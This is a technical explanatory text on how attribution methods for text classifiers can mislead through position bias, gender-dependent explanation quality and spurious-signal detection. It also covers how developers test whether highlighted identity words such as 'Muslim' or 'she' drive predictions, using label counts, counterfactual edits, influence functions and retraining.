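A method that finds strong signals may still produce misleading highlights when the signal is weak or absent. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this on randomly labelled, meaningless texts of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas. Since nothing in these texts predicts the label, each position should get the top score about 5% of the time.

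They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer and somewhat larger relative, ten times each on three such datasets. For six attribution methods, they counted how often each position and each kind of token had the top score in 1,000 test texts. They measured how far these counts were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. The table shows the distances for four methods and the averages for all six.

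| Texts made of | Model | Gradient, position | Integrated gradients, position | LIME, position | SHAP, position | Average, position | Average, kind of token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | BERT | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| "table", "the", full stops | ModernBERT | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Full stops, commas | BERT | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
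| Full stops, commas | ModernBERT | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Various punctuation marks | BERT | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Various punctuation marks | ModernBERT | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The plain gradient usually had the strongest position preference. Its largest distance, 0.66, was for ModernBERT on full stops and commas, where it strongly favoured the first token. A method would get the same distance if it gave the top score to the same position in about three quarters of the texts and spread the rest evenly. BERT's attributions leaned towards the end of the text. ModernBERT had weaker position preferences on average, but stronger preferences for particular tokens.

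Some of these preferences may reflect the models rather than the methods, since a network trained on random labels may still respond more to some positions than to others. But the methods also disagreed about the same trained models, so the models can't be the only cause. Kamp and colleagues found that the method that differed most from the others was usually also the furthest from an even spread. Two standard faithfulness measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, did not detect the problem. They were close to zero for every method, because removing tokens hardly changes a prediction that is little more than a guess.

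The gradient's poor result here is consistent with its success in the planted-token test. Bastings and colleagues put their tokens at random positions, and the gradient norm found them regardless of position. Apparently a decisive word can outweigh a bias toward certain positions, but without such a word, the bias may determine which words are highlighted. The two teams may also have computed scores from the gradient differently, and that choice had a large effect in the planted-token test.

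In the second experiment, both models classified whether three-sentence passages of real text described causes and effects, and did so almost perfectly. Each passage appeared in all six sentence orders, so the most important sentence should have been first, second and third equally often. On BERT, the top score fell slightly too often in the last sentence, especially in passages without causal language. In those passages, the methods also gave more of their top scores to punctuation and to function words such as "the".

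In a review that begins "She gives a dull performance", plain gradients on ModernBERT may give "She" a high score partly because it is the first word. The developer can compare that score with the scores of other first words, such as "It" or "Tom", to see whether the pronoun stands out. The developer can also move the pronoun, as in "In this film, she gives a dull performance", and see whether it is still highlighted. The position effect applies to the start of the whole input, not to a "She" that opens the fifth sentence.

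Pronouns are also function words, although Kamp and colleagues did not test them. A highlight on "she" is probably weakest as evidence when the model predicts a label that means something is absent, such as "non-toxic", because the method then has no insult to highlight and may highlight a minor word instead.

### Attributions that are better for one gender

A developer may compare the average scores of "he" and "she" to see whether a model treats men and women differently. This assumes that the attribution method works equally well on texts about both. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with six methods and five language models on three tasks: identifying gender in sentences from GECOBench, detecting gender stereotypes, and predicting from short records whether people would reoffend.

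The researchers rated the attributions for each text on three qualities:

- For faithfulness, the researchers removed or weakened words according to their scores and recorded the change in the prediction.
- Robustness is how little the scores change when the input changes very slightly.
- Complexity is how widely the scores spread over the words. Concentrated scores are easier to read.

They then compared the ratings for male and female texts, using Cohen's $d$ as the effect size:

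$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_M - \bar{x}_F}{\sqrt{(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_F^2)/2}}$$

The effect size is the difference between the average ratings for male and female texts, divided by a typical standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

Of 5,040 comparisons, 72.4% showed a statistically significant gender difference, and 54.8% showed one with an effect size of at least 0.2 in either direction. The share with an effect this large ranged from 49% for integrated gradients to 59% for SHAP and 60% for integrated gradients multiplied by the input. Robustness differed by at least this much in 85% of runs on GECOBench sentences, 45% on the reoffending task and 42% on the stereotype task.

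In GECOBench sentences where every gendered word changes, BERT's attributions had higher comprehensiveness for female sentences, meaning that removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence more. The average effect was large for the gradient (−1.68), LIME (−1.46) and SHAP (−1.42), but only −0.31 for integrated gradients. When only the words for the subject changed, the effects were between −0.17 and −0.32. The large effects also varied greatly between training runs.

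BERT and GPT-2 models trained from scratch on GECOBench sentences alone showed similar differences. Since these sentences are balanced by gender, Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods themselves contribute to the differences.

The faithfulness gap could also come from the classifier's default prediction. Suppose a gender classifier gives "male" a probability of 0.8 when a sentence contains no gendered words. It gives "male" a probability of 0.99 for "He is in the kitchen" and "female" 0.99 for "She is in the kitchen", and the attribution method correctly highlights the pronoun both times. Removing "He" lowers the probability of "male" by 0.19, while removing "She" lowers the probability of "female" by 0.79. The attribution for the female sentence then looks much more faithful, although the method did equally well on both. This explanation fits the study's finding that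 the direction of the gap was often the same for all methods applied to a given model.

The reoffending task is less exposed to this problem because gender is not the label, but it compares records of different men and women rather than matched pairs. RoBERTa, the largest model, showed relatively few differences on this task, but Dhaini and colleagues' accuracy figures show that it gave everyone the same prediction, so its attributions had little to explain. The result is therefore weak support for their suggestion that larger models may help.

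These gaps make it unsafe to compare highlights on "he" and "she" directly, whatever the cause. If "she" has an average score of 0.4 and "he" 0.3, the model may rely more on "she", or the method may underestimate the model's reliance on "he". The model may also rely on the two words unequally when their scores are equal. Before comparing highlights, a developer should check, separately for male and female texts, whether changing a high-scoring word changes the prediction substantially.

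### Models without the fault, and faults nobody suspects

A highlight can also suggest a problem that the model does not have. The best-known evidence comes from images. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They gave some models a spurious signal to learn, such as a hospital tag that appeared only on young children's X-rays. They called a model spurious if adding the signal to other images produced the label linked to that signal more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

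The researchers compared attribution maps with a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hospital tag across four gradient-based methods.

| Measure | What it compares | Better if | Hand X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | A spurious model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag | High | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
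| Cause for concern | Maps of untagged images from a spurious and a normal model | Low | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| False alarm | Maps of tagged images from a normal and a spurious model | Low | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.73 |

The methods could therefore find a visible tag when the researchers knew to look for it, but they also marked the tag in models that ignored it. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's map matched the ideal "tag only" map with a similarity of 0.71 in the spurious models and 0.76 in the normal ones. A developer using these maps would have been about as likely to suspect a normal model as a spurious one. When the signal was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even if the researchers knew about it.

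In the second row, the developer does not know the signal and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions do not reliably reveal the fault here. Most of the similarity scores between the two models' maps for hand X-rays were between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers count as weak, so the maps did differ. But the maps could not highlight a tag that was not in the image, and a developer rarely has a normal model for comparison.

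In the same study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a model, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating for a spurious model was 3 with attribution maps and 4 with no explanation, whether or not people were warned about possible spurious signals. The maps may have made people somewhat more doubtful, but did not lead them to reject the model.

Text is easier in one respect, because a developer doesn't have to suspect a particular word beforehand. They can compute scores over a whole dataset and rank the words, as Bracamonte and colleagues did when they found "women". This works only if the texts contain the word and the method scores it correctly. If a developer checks a few dozen comments and none contains the word "Muslim", they won't learn how the model treats it.

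Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged this pessimistic conclusion, first by criticising the three measures. In a test with simulated attribution maps, noise scored 0.965 for known signal detection and ideal maps scored 1.000, so a useless method would have looked almost perfect. This problem may depend on how the noise was generated, since Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images.

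As an alternative, they trained a second classifier to tell from an attribution map whether the model that produced it was spurious. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal image models. They trained the second classifier on the maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the maps from the other 30. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the maps contained no usable information.

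With integrated gradients maps, accuracy was 72% to 83% on one set of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another. On the second set, accuracy was at least 98% even for images that did not contain the signal and were not in the class linked to it. People could see no obvious difference in such maps.

These findings are compatible with those of Adebayo and colleagues. The maps contain traces of the fault, but people cannot read them. The second classifier also had an advantage over a developer who has only one model and does not suspect the bias, because it had learned from 70 models with the same planted signal.

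### Classifiers that write before they answer

Many developers now classify comments by prompting a language model. If the model outputs a label immediately, as the GPT-2 classifier with the actors' names did, attribution works much as before. A model that first writes out its reasoning raises a new problem. Each word it generates becomes part of the input for the next, so the label depends on the model's own text as well as on the comment.

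Suppose a model sometimes describes a comment as sexual content in its reasoning, and then assigns the label "toxic" with the logit

$$z = -2 + 0.2 \cdot \text{gay} + 4 \cdot \text{sexual}$$

Here "gay" is 1 if the comment contains that word, and "sexual" is 1 if the model's reasoning contains that description. Suppose also that the model writes "sexual" exactly when the comment contains "gay". For "I am a gay man", the logit is 2.2 and the probability of "toxic" is 0.90.

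An attribution method that explains only the final label gives "sexual" a score of 4 and "gay" a score of 0.2. Deleting "gay" but keeping the original reasoning lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88. If the model instead writes new reasoning from the comment without "gay", the logit falls to −2 and the probability to 0.12. The word's full effect is 4.2 logits, 21 times its attribution score. A low score on an input word therefore no longer shows that the word had little influence, because the word may have affected the label through the reasoning.

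Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading such scores as an explanation of the prompt's influence. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a language model as it answered 120 short questions. On average, the text the model had generated so far received 29% of the total attribution, and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens that carry no content.

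The analyst can instead hold the generated text fixed, so the model still reads it but only the prompt can receive attribution. In Nguyen's experiment, this changed nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens. But it does not solve the problem in the toxicity example. With the reasoning fixed, "gay" still scores 0.2, because the method measures only the word's direct effect on the label.

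A third option is to explain the probability of the entire response, including the reasoning. This would give "gay" credit for making "sexual" likely, but it would also give prompt words credit for parts of the response unrelated to the label. To find a word's full effect on the label, the developer has to change the word, let the model write new reasoning, and compare the labels. If the model samples its answers at random, this takes several runs for each version.

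Nguyen's answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the figure of 29% may not hold for classifiers that write several paragraphs of reasoning. The experiments also showed that integrated gradients can lose completeness, the property that its scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input. This happens because the tested model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the choice can switch abruptly along the path from baseline to input. With 200 steps, the median gap was 47% of the change in output. Fixing the choice of subnetworks reduced it to 17%. The word rankings were still useful, since removing tokens in the order of their scores affected the output more than removing them in random order for 91% of the generated tokens tested.

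## Testing whether a highlighted word drives predictions

A highlight on "Muslim" suggests that changing the word would change the classifier's prediction. A developer can check this directly by making the change. The other tests in the table help decide which words deserve that check, how far to trust its result, and where the classifier's reliance on a word came from.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
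|---|---|---|
| Count the labels of training texts that contain the word | The association in the data is chance | Whether the model learned it |
| Look at texts that contain the word but have the opposite label | The model only seems to follow the word because the labels do | Whether something else in these texts causes the errors |
| Edit the word out and compare the two predictions | The rest of the text explains the prediction | Whether this text is typical |
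| Repeat the edit on many texts | The change is a quirk of one text | Where the reliance came from |
| Find influential training texts | Very little, but it suggests which texts to read | Whether those texts caused the reliance |
| Retrain on balanced data | The association in the data plays no part | What causes any reliance that remains |

### Counting labels

The odds ratio measures how strongly a word goes with a label. If $a$ toxic and $b$ harmless comments contain the word, and $c$ toxic and $d$ harmless comments do not, then

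$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues counted, about 370 toxic and 270 harmless comments contained "gay", which gives an odds ratio of about 13.

A rare word can have a huge odds ratio by chance. Gardner and colleagues point out that ranking words only by how strongly they are associated with a label puts words that occur only once at the top. Fisher's exact test accounts for frequency by giving the probability of counts at least as lopsided as those observed if the word and the label were unrelated.

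For a developer who tests thousands of words, the Bonferroni correction that Gardner and colleagues used is so strict that it misses many weaker associations. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows some false discoveries but limits their expected share. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and accepts the $k$ associations with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 words and $\alpha = 0.05$, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.00005 for every word. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, 0.005 is low enough if 100 words reach it.

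In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated this search. GPT-4o read batches of training texts without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For example, one pattern for film reviews returns true if the review contains "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible". Because the patterns are code, the researchers could count exactly how many texts matched each one.

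GPT-4o generated 1,695 candidate patterns from a sample of 5,000 comments in CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 223. A pattern then had to pass Fisher's test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, first on 70% of the sample and again on the other 30%. Of the patterns that passed, the researchers kept the ten that scored best on a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

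Six of the ten features contained identity words. They covered six of the eight identities that the dataset's annotators had marked, including Muslim, Black and LGBTQ, although the pipeline was not given those annotations. It missed "male" and "female", so a developer who tested only the listed words would not have tested gender. The list also includes insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are legitimate cues for toxicity even though the pipeline treats every feature it finds as spurious.

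This kind of search finds only words that correlate with the label, so it misses the third of the four cases described earlier, in which a model relies on a word that has no such correlation. If an attribution tool has highlighted a sensitive word, the developer should test edits to that word even if the counts show no correlation with the label.

### Texts whose label contradicts the word

If most comments containing "Muslim" are toxic, a model that flags them will usually be right, whichever words it uses. The harmless comments are more informative. For a feature $b$ that goes with label $y_k$, Ravuru and Srivastava calculate

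$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = y_k \mid b = 1,\ y \ne y_k)$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. For "Muslim" in a toxicity model, the rate is how often the model flags harmless comments that contain the word. The researchers compare this with the rate in texts without the feature, and a feature passes if the rate is significantly higher in texts that contain it.

All ten CivilComments features passed this screen, and so did all ten features from a second task, language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The features that passed include one that failed the next test. The screen can mislead because texts that contain a word differ from the rest in other ways. For example, harmless comments about Muslims may discuss terrorism more often than other harmless comments do, so the model may be reacting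 to "bomb" rather than to the mention of Muslims.

### Editing the word out

An edit avoids this problem because each text serves as its own comparison. For text $x_j$ and its edited version $x_j^{\text{cf}}$, the paired change is

$$\Delta p_j = p(y_k \mid x_j^{\text{cf}}) - p(y_k \mid x_j)$$

In UNMASK, GPT-4o wrote the edits. Code then checked that the feature was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the correct label had not changed. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. UNMASK counted a feature as used by the model if the average probability of $y_k$ fell by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test was significant at the 1% level. A human reviewer read 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the label and 98 removed the feature.

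Swapping the highlighted word has to leave the correct label unchanged. If the label changes, as it does when "I hate women" becomes "I hate oranges", a good model should change its prediction too.

The results for BERT on CivilComments were large. The table shows six of the ten features.

| Feature | Average change in the probability of "toxic" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 |
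| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 |
| Interjections | −24.3 |

All ten features passed on both BERT and RoBERTa, a related model. But when a comment contained several of the features, the edit removed all of them at once. The toy toxicity model, for example, gives "You are a gay idiot" a probability of 0.88. Rewriting the sentence as "You are useless" removes both words, keeps the insult and lowers the probability to 0.12. With joint removal, the measured effect of "gay" would be the whole 76-point drop, although removing "gay" alone lowers the probability by only 26 points.

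Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are upper limits on each feature's own effect. They also ran a stricter test on BERT that removes one feature and keeps the others. Nine of the ten features still passed, all except interjections (p = 0.068). This is good evidence that BERT uses the identity words, but the effect sizes in the table don't reliably show how much it uses them.

These numbers also don't measure how many harmless comments the model flags. In the language inference experiment, the researchers edited texts that carried the label associated with the feature. If they did the same here, the comments were toxic both before and after editing. The drop of 67 points would then mean that BERT often misses insults that use different words, and the drop for religious keywords might mean that it misses attacks that don't name their target. A developer worried about false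 alarms should edit harmless comments and report those results separately.

The choice of replacement affects the result, as it does with necessity scores. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, tested a BERT sentiment model on film reviews that included a rating out of ten. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions. Subtracting it from ten, so that a 9 became a 1, changed 34%. Deletion alone would have greatly understated the ratings' effect. For a sensitive token, it makes sense to try both leaving out the group and naming another group.

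### How many texts are enough?

In the language inference results, the feature with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, was true when the first sentence contained "always", "all" or "every" and the second contained "never", "none" or "no". It was associated with the label "contradiction", but it failed verification on both BERT and RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model does not necessarily use a feature that has a high odds ratio in the data.

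The conclusion is right, but this feature is weak evidence for it. Its average change was −7.4 points, larger than the −6.8 and −6.7 for two features that passed on BERT. But it had only 27 pairs of texts, compared with 78 and 75 for those two, because the pattern is rare and half of its accepted edits were repeated versions of the same originals. The researchers estimated the test's power, the probability of detecting an effect of the observed size, at 0.34. Raising the power to 0.8 at their 1% significance level would take about 120 pairs.

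Three other features for "contradiction" passed on BERT but not on RoBERTa in all three training runs, although both models learned from the same data and the researchers tested them with the same edits. For one of these features, RoBERTa's average change was almost exactly zero across 78 pairs. Word counts could not have predicted the difference between the models, because they were identical for both.

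Such cases are easier to judge from a confidence interval than from a verdict of "used" or "not used". An interval from −16 to +2 points is compatible with a large effect or none, whereas an interval from −0.5 to +0.5 shows that the average effect is negligible. The developer should also check individual changes, since they can cancel out in the average, as they did for some systems in the 2018 emotion competition.

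### The null result for sentiment

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran their pipeline on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. It again selected ten features for each, with an average odds ratio of about 5. Nearly all of the features were lists of sentiment words. Five features on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test, and none passed. The average change was −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB.

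The researchers had expected this result. Sentiment words correlate with the label because they express what the task measures, so the researchers see the result as a sign that their test can distinguish real cues from shortcuts. In an appendix, they go further and describe these words as correlations that the models have learned to ignore.

The test cannot show that. Its instructions forbid replacing a listed word with a synonym, but they also require the label to stay the same. If a negative review loses the word "terrible", it has to express its negativity in some other way. Consider a toy model of negative sentiment:

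$$z = -2 + 5 \cdot \text{terrible} + 5 \cdot \text{regret}$$

The model gives "The ending is terrible" a logit of 3, or a 0.95 probability of being negative. An editor who has to keep the review negative might write "I regret watching the ending", which also gets 0.95 even though the model relied heavily on "terrible" in the original. Without "terrible" or "regret", the probability is 0.12. Reliance is also hard to detect in long reviews. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so plenty of other negative words remain to keep the prediction near certainty.

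BERT recognised these reviews about equally well after the edits, so it does not depend on a few keywords. By contrast, edits made under the same requirement caused large drops for the toxicity model. BERT may still use sentiment words, however. In the same study, erasing the directions in the model's internal representation that encode these features lowered its accuracy on IMDB from 92% to 72%, although the erasure probably removed much more than the listed words. The sentiment experiment used only one model and one training run.

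Pronouns are easier to test because "she" expresses no sentiment, so an editor can change it to "he" without adding anything to keep the review negative. If the swap barely changed the predictions in a large sample, that would be good evidence that the model does not distinguish the two pronouns.

### Comparing highlights between datasets

A developer with data from two sources can look for words that matter in only one of them. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, used this idea to sort highlighted words. They measured importance with attention scores, which are weights inside BERT that control how much each token contributes to the model's summary of the text. They ran the same sentiment model on two datasets, such as film and restaurant reviews, averaged each word's scores over each dataset and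 rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. Then they subtracted one from the other:

$$D_t = \tilde{I}^{A}_t - \tilde{I}^{B}_t$$

A word with a large difference matters in dataset A but not in B. "Good" matters in both, while "Spielberg" matters only in film reviews. "Delicious" also has a large difference because it matters only in restaurant reviews, but it is a good cue there. A further step therefore replaces each suspicious word with synonyms or related words and measures the change in accuracy. For instance, replacing "bread" with "loaf" in a negative review of a kitchen product made the model classify the review as positive.

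For each word, three annotators then judged whether it determined the sentiment of the sentences it appeared in. The table shows how many of the top 50 words they considered shortcuts after each step.

| Dataset | Importance only | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (mostly restaurants) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

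Comparing datasets did little by itself for film reviews, and even after the last step two thirds of the suspected words were legitimate. Wang and colleagues had more success with gender, using short biographies of surgeons and physicians. Earlier researchers had removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender a strong clue to occupation, which also made the association easier to find than most. Six of the ten highest-ranked words were pronouns or titles such as "she" and "ms.", and the top 50 included nine of the twelve gendered words on a list of forbidden cues.

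The method has a serious weakness when applied to identity words. Ravuru and Srivastava object that it assumes the shortcut is missing from at least one dataset, which is rarely true when the datasets share the same labelling practices. If "gay" is overrepresented in toxic comments on both Wikipedia and a news site, the word will look like a stable and therefore genuine cue. Synonyms do not solve the problem either, because a model that penalises "gay" may also penalise "homosexual".

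### Tracing a prediction to training texts

Once edits have shown that a model relies on a word, the developer will want to know which training texts taught it to. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if the developer removed one training example and trained the model again. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied them to BERT. The influence of training example $z_i$ on the prediction for a text $x_t$ is

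$$I(z_i, x_t) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's error, here relative to the label it predicted for $x_t$, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The gradient on the right describes how training on $z_i$ changes the parameters. The Hessian matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and adjusts this change for the curvature of the loss around the trained model. The gradient on the left measures whether the adjusted change makes the model more confident in its prediction. A positive influence means that removing $z_i$ should make the model less confident in its prediction, and a negative influence means the opposite.

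To check the influence estimates, Han and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence on a sentiment prediction and retrained the model. Its confidence fell by 6.0% on average, compared with 1.7% after removing a random 10%. The influence estimates were also consistent with the highlights, since training reviews that contained the most strongly highlighted word and had the predicted label tended to have more influence. In language inference, however, the highlights and influence estimates did not match, possibly because those predictions depend more on how words in the two sentences relate.

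Reading influential texts takes time, and it may not be obvious what made them influential. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore combined influence with token attribution. They took the gradient of the influence with respect to the words of the training example:

$$\nabla_{x_i} I(x_t, z_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the text of $z_i$. The result highlights words in the training text instead of the text that the model is classifying. Counting the top words over many influential examples gives a list of words that may drive predictions. The researchers recommend collecting difficult test texts first, computing both kinds of attribution, looking for recurring words or patterns, and then editing the texts to check whether those words or patterns affect the predictions.

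In a hate speech model trained on 5,000 tweets, this procedure identified "white", "trash", "you" and several punctuation marks. Masking "white" changed the prediction in 33.3% of the tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random word. The model clearly relied on "white", but this doesn't show that it is biased, because the word may often have been part of the insult "white trash". The developer would need to test harmless tweets containing "white" separately.

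The combination also helped people in a small study. Nine graduate students tried to identify words that the researchers had planted in film reviews. Some were pronouns, with male ones appearing only in positive training reviews and female ones only in negative training reviews. The students identified 3.7% of the planted words with influential examples alone, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 47.0% with the combined method. The combined method depends on having test texts that reveal the problem, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues call its biggest limitation.

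Later work has made influence functions look less reliable. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks, and the Hessian is so large that researchers have to approximate it. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly in most of the settings it tested, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting data. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested methods of this kind on finding toxic and biased training texts. The methods did well until the researchers added examples of safe behaviour, many of which the methods mistook for unsafe ones. The added examples barely affected the performance of classifiers built to detect unsafe text.

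In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that show a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. The training texts that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact. So when a classifier raises a false alarm on a comment about Muslims, the top-ranked training comments may share its topic or style without containing the highlighted word.

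One of their techniques could make the ranking more specific. For two sentences that differ in a single respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", they subtract one influence from the other:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^{+}) - I(z, s^{-})$$

A developer could do the same with "My Muslim neighbour called" and "My Christian neighbour called" to look for training comments that affect the two sentences differently.

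Removing any one of the roughly 370 toxic Wikipedia comments that contained "gay" would leave the word's association with toxicity almost intact, so a word can have a strong effect that no single training text explains. Han and colleagues warn that finding a suspected artefact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used it. Influence scores are most useful for choosing which comments to reread for labelling mistakes.

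### Retraining on balanced data

A developer can test the suspected cause directly by changing the training data so that the word no longer goes with the label, training a new model, and repeating the earlier edits. If the edits no longer change the predictions, the association was probably responsible. If they still do, the model may have learned the association in pretraining or may be learning it through related words.

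The comparison needs a control, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Dixon and colleagues used the models trained with random passages as their control. Training each version several times is also advisable.

Adding edited texts can also balance the data, but the edited texts can have associations of their own. Gardner and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a word loses its association with a label in the edited texts if the edits reverse the label about half the time. If every edit reverses the label and leaves the word in place, a word that was typical of negative reviews becomes typical of positive ones. They found this difference in two real datasets. For questions about a passage, edits changed the label 43% of the time for a typical word, and almost no word in the edited texts still had a detectable association. For IMDB reviews, the edits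 always changed the label, and the associations in the edited texts were about as strong as those in the originals.

Removing every text that contains the word from the training data is less conclusive. Sindlinger and colleagues review studies with conflicting findings on whether language models can learn a pattern from indirect evidence after researchers remove all direct examples. A toxicity model trained on data without the word "gay" might still penalise it because the word's pretrained embedding is close to that of "homosexual".

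### Two diagnoses

The following examples use invented numbers. In the first, an attribution tool often highlights "she" in film reviews that a sentiment model classifies as negative. In the second, it highlights "Muslim" in comments that a toxicity model flags.

| Test | "She" in film reviews | "Muslim" in comments |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts with the word | 4,000, of which 2,400 negative | 1,000, of which 300 toxic |
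| Training texts without the word | 16,000, of which 7,600 negative | 99,000, of which 9,700 toxic |
| Odds ratio | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Errors on positive or harmless texts with the word | 12% | 24% |
| Errors on positive or harmless texts without it | 7% | 4% |
| Average change after the edit, in points | −0.1 (400 reviews) | −22 (300 harmless comments) |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.3 to 0.1 | −24 to −20 |

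Changing "she" to "he" barely affects the predictions, even though the word's association in the training data is far too strong for chance and the model makes more mistakes on positive reviews that contain it. The developer tests this on 400 reviews, also changing names and other gendered words. No prediction moves by more than 8 points, and none changes from positive to negative or back. Replacing the pronoun with "the lead" makes no difference either, so the model does not simply penalise both pronouns.

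The extra errors come from reviews of horror films. The model wrongly rejects 15% of positive horror reviews and 5% of other positive reviews, whether or not they contain "she". Horror makes up 70% of the positive test reviews with the pronoun and only 20% of those without it, so the error rates are 12% and 7%. The data therefore contain an association that the model does not use, and the highlight is the attribution method's error. Retraining the model with "she" removed would not help. The developer should try another attribution method and work on how the model handles words such as "terrifying".

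"Muslim" fails the same test badly. Removing it from 300 harmless comments, for example by changing "My Muslim neighbour called" to "My neighbour called", lowers the average probability of "toxic" from 0.34 to 0.12. Replacing it with "Christian" lowers the average to 0.17, so most of the effect is specific to the word "Muslim". The model is biased because it relies on the word where the task gives it no reason to.

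To find the cause, the developer looks at the training comments with the most influence on the false alarms. Many of them mention Muslims and are labeled "toxic" but seem harmless. New raters read all 300 comments labeled toxic that contain the word and reject 140 of the labels (47%), compared with 8% in a sample of other comments labeled toxic. The developer corrects the 140 labels and trains three new models, then trains three more on the original labels as a control.

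With the corrected labels, the average change after the edit shrinks from −22 to −6 points, while in the control models it stays between −21 and −23. Labelling errors therefore caused most of the bias. The corrected models still flag 95 of 100 real attacks on Muslims, compared with 97 before, so they still use the word where it identifies a target. The remaining 6 points could come from the choice of comments or from pretraining. To find out which, the developer would need comments from another source or a different pretrained model.

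## Whether highlights reveal unfair treatment

Experiments give much more support for using attribution scores to detect unfairness in a toxicity model than for using them to choose the fairer of several models. A developer with scores for thousands of comments might suspect that a model treats comments about Muslims or gay people unfairly if "Muslim" or "gay" scores highly, and might prefer a model for which these words score lower. Whether either inference holds depends on what the developer means by unfairness.

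### Two measures of unfairness

Group disparity compares how often a model makes mistakes about different groups. Let $m_g$ be an error rate for comments that mention group $g$, and $\bar{m}$ the average of these rates over the set of groups $G$. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, define the disparity as

$$\mathrm{Disp}_m = \sum_{g \in G} |m_g - \bar{m}|$$

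The error rate can be either the false positive rate (the share of harmless comments that the model flags) or the false negative rate (the share of toxic comments that it misses). With two groups, the disparity is the difference between their rates.

Individual unfairness compares versions of a single comment. If comment $x$ mentions group $g$, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment after a counterfactual swap to group $g'$, then

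$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \Bigl|\, f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1} \sum_{g' \ne g} f_{\hat{y}}(x^{(g')}) \Bigr|$$

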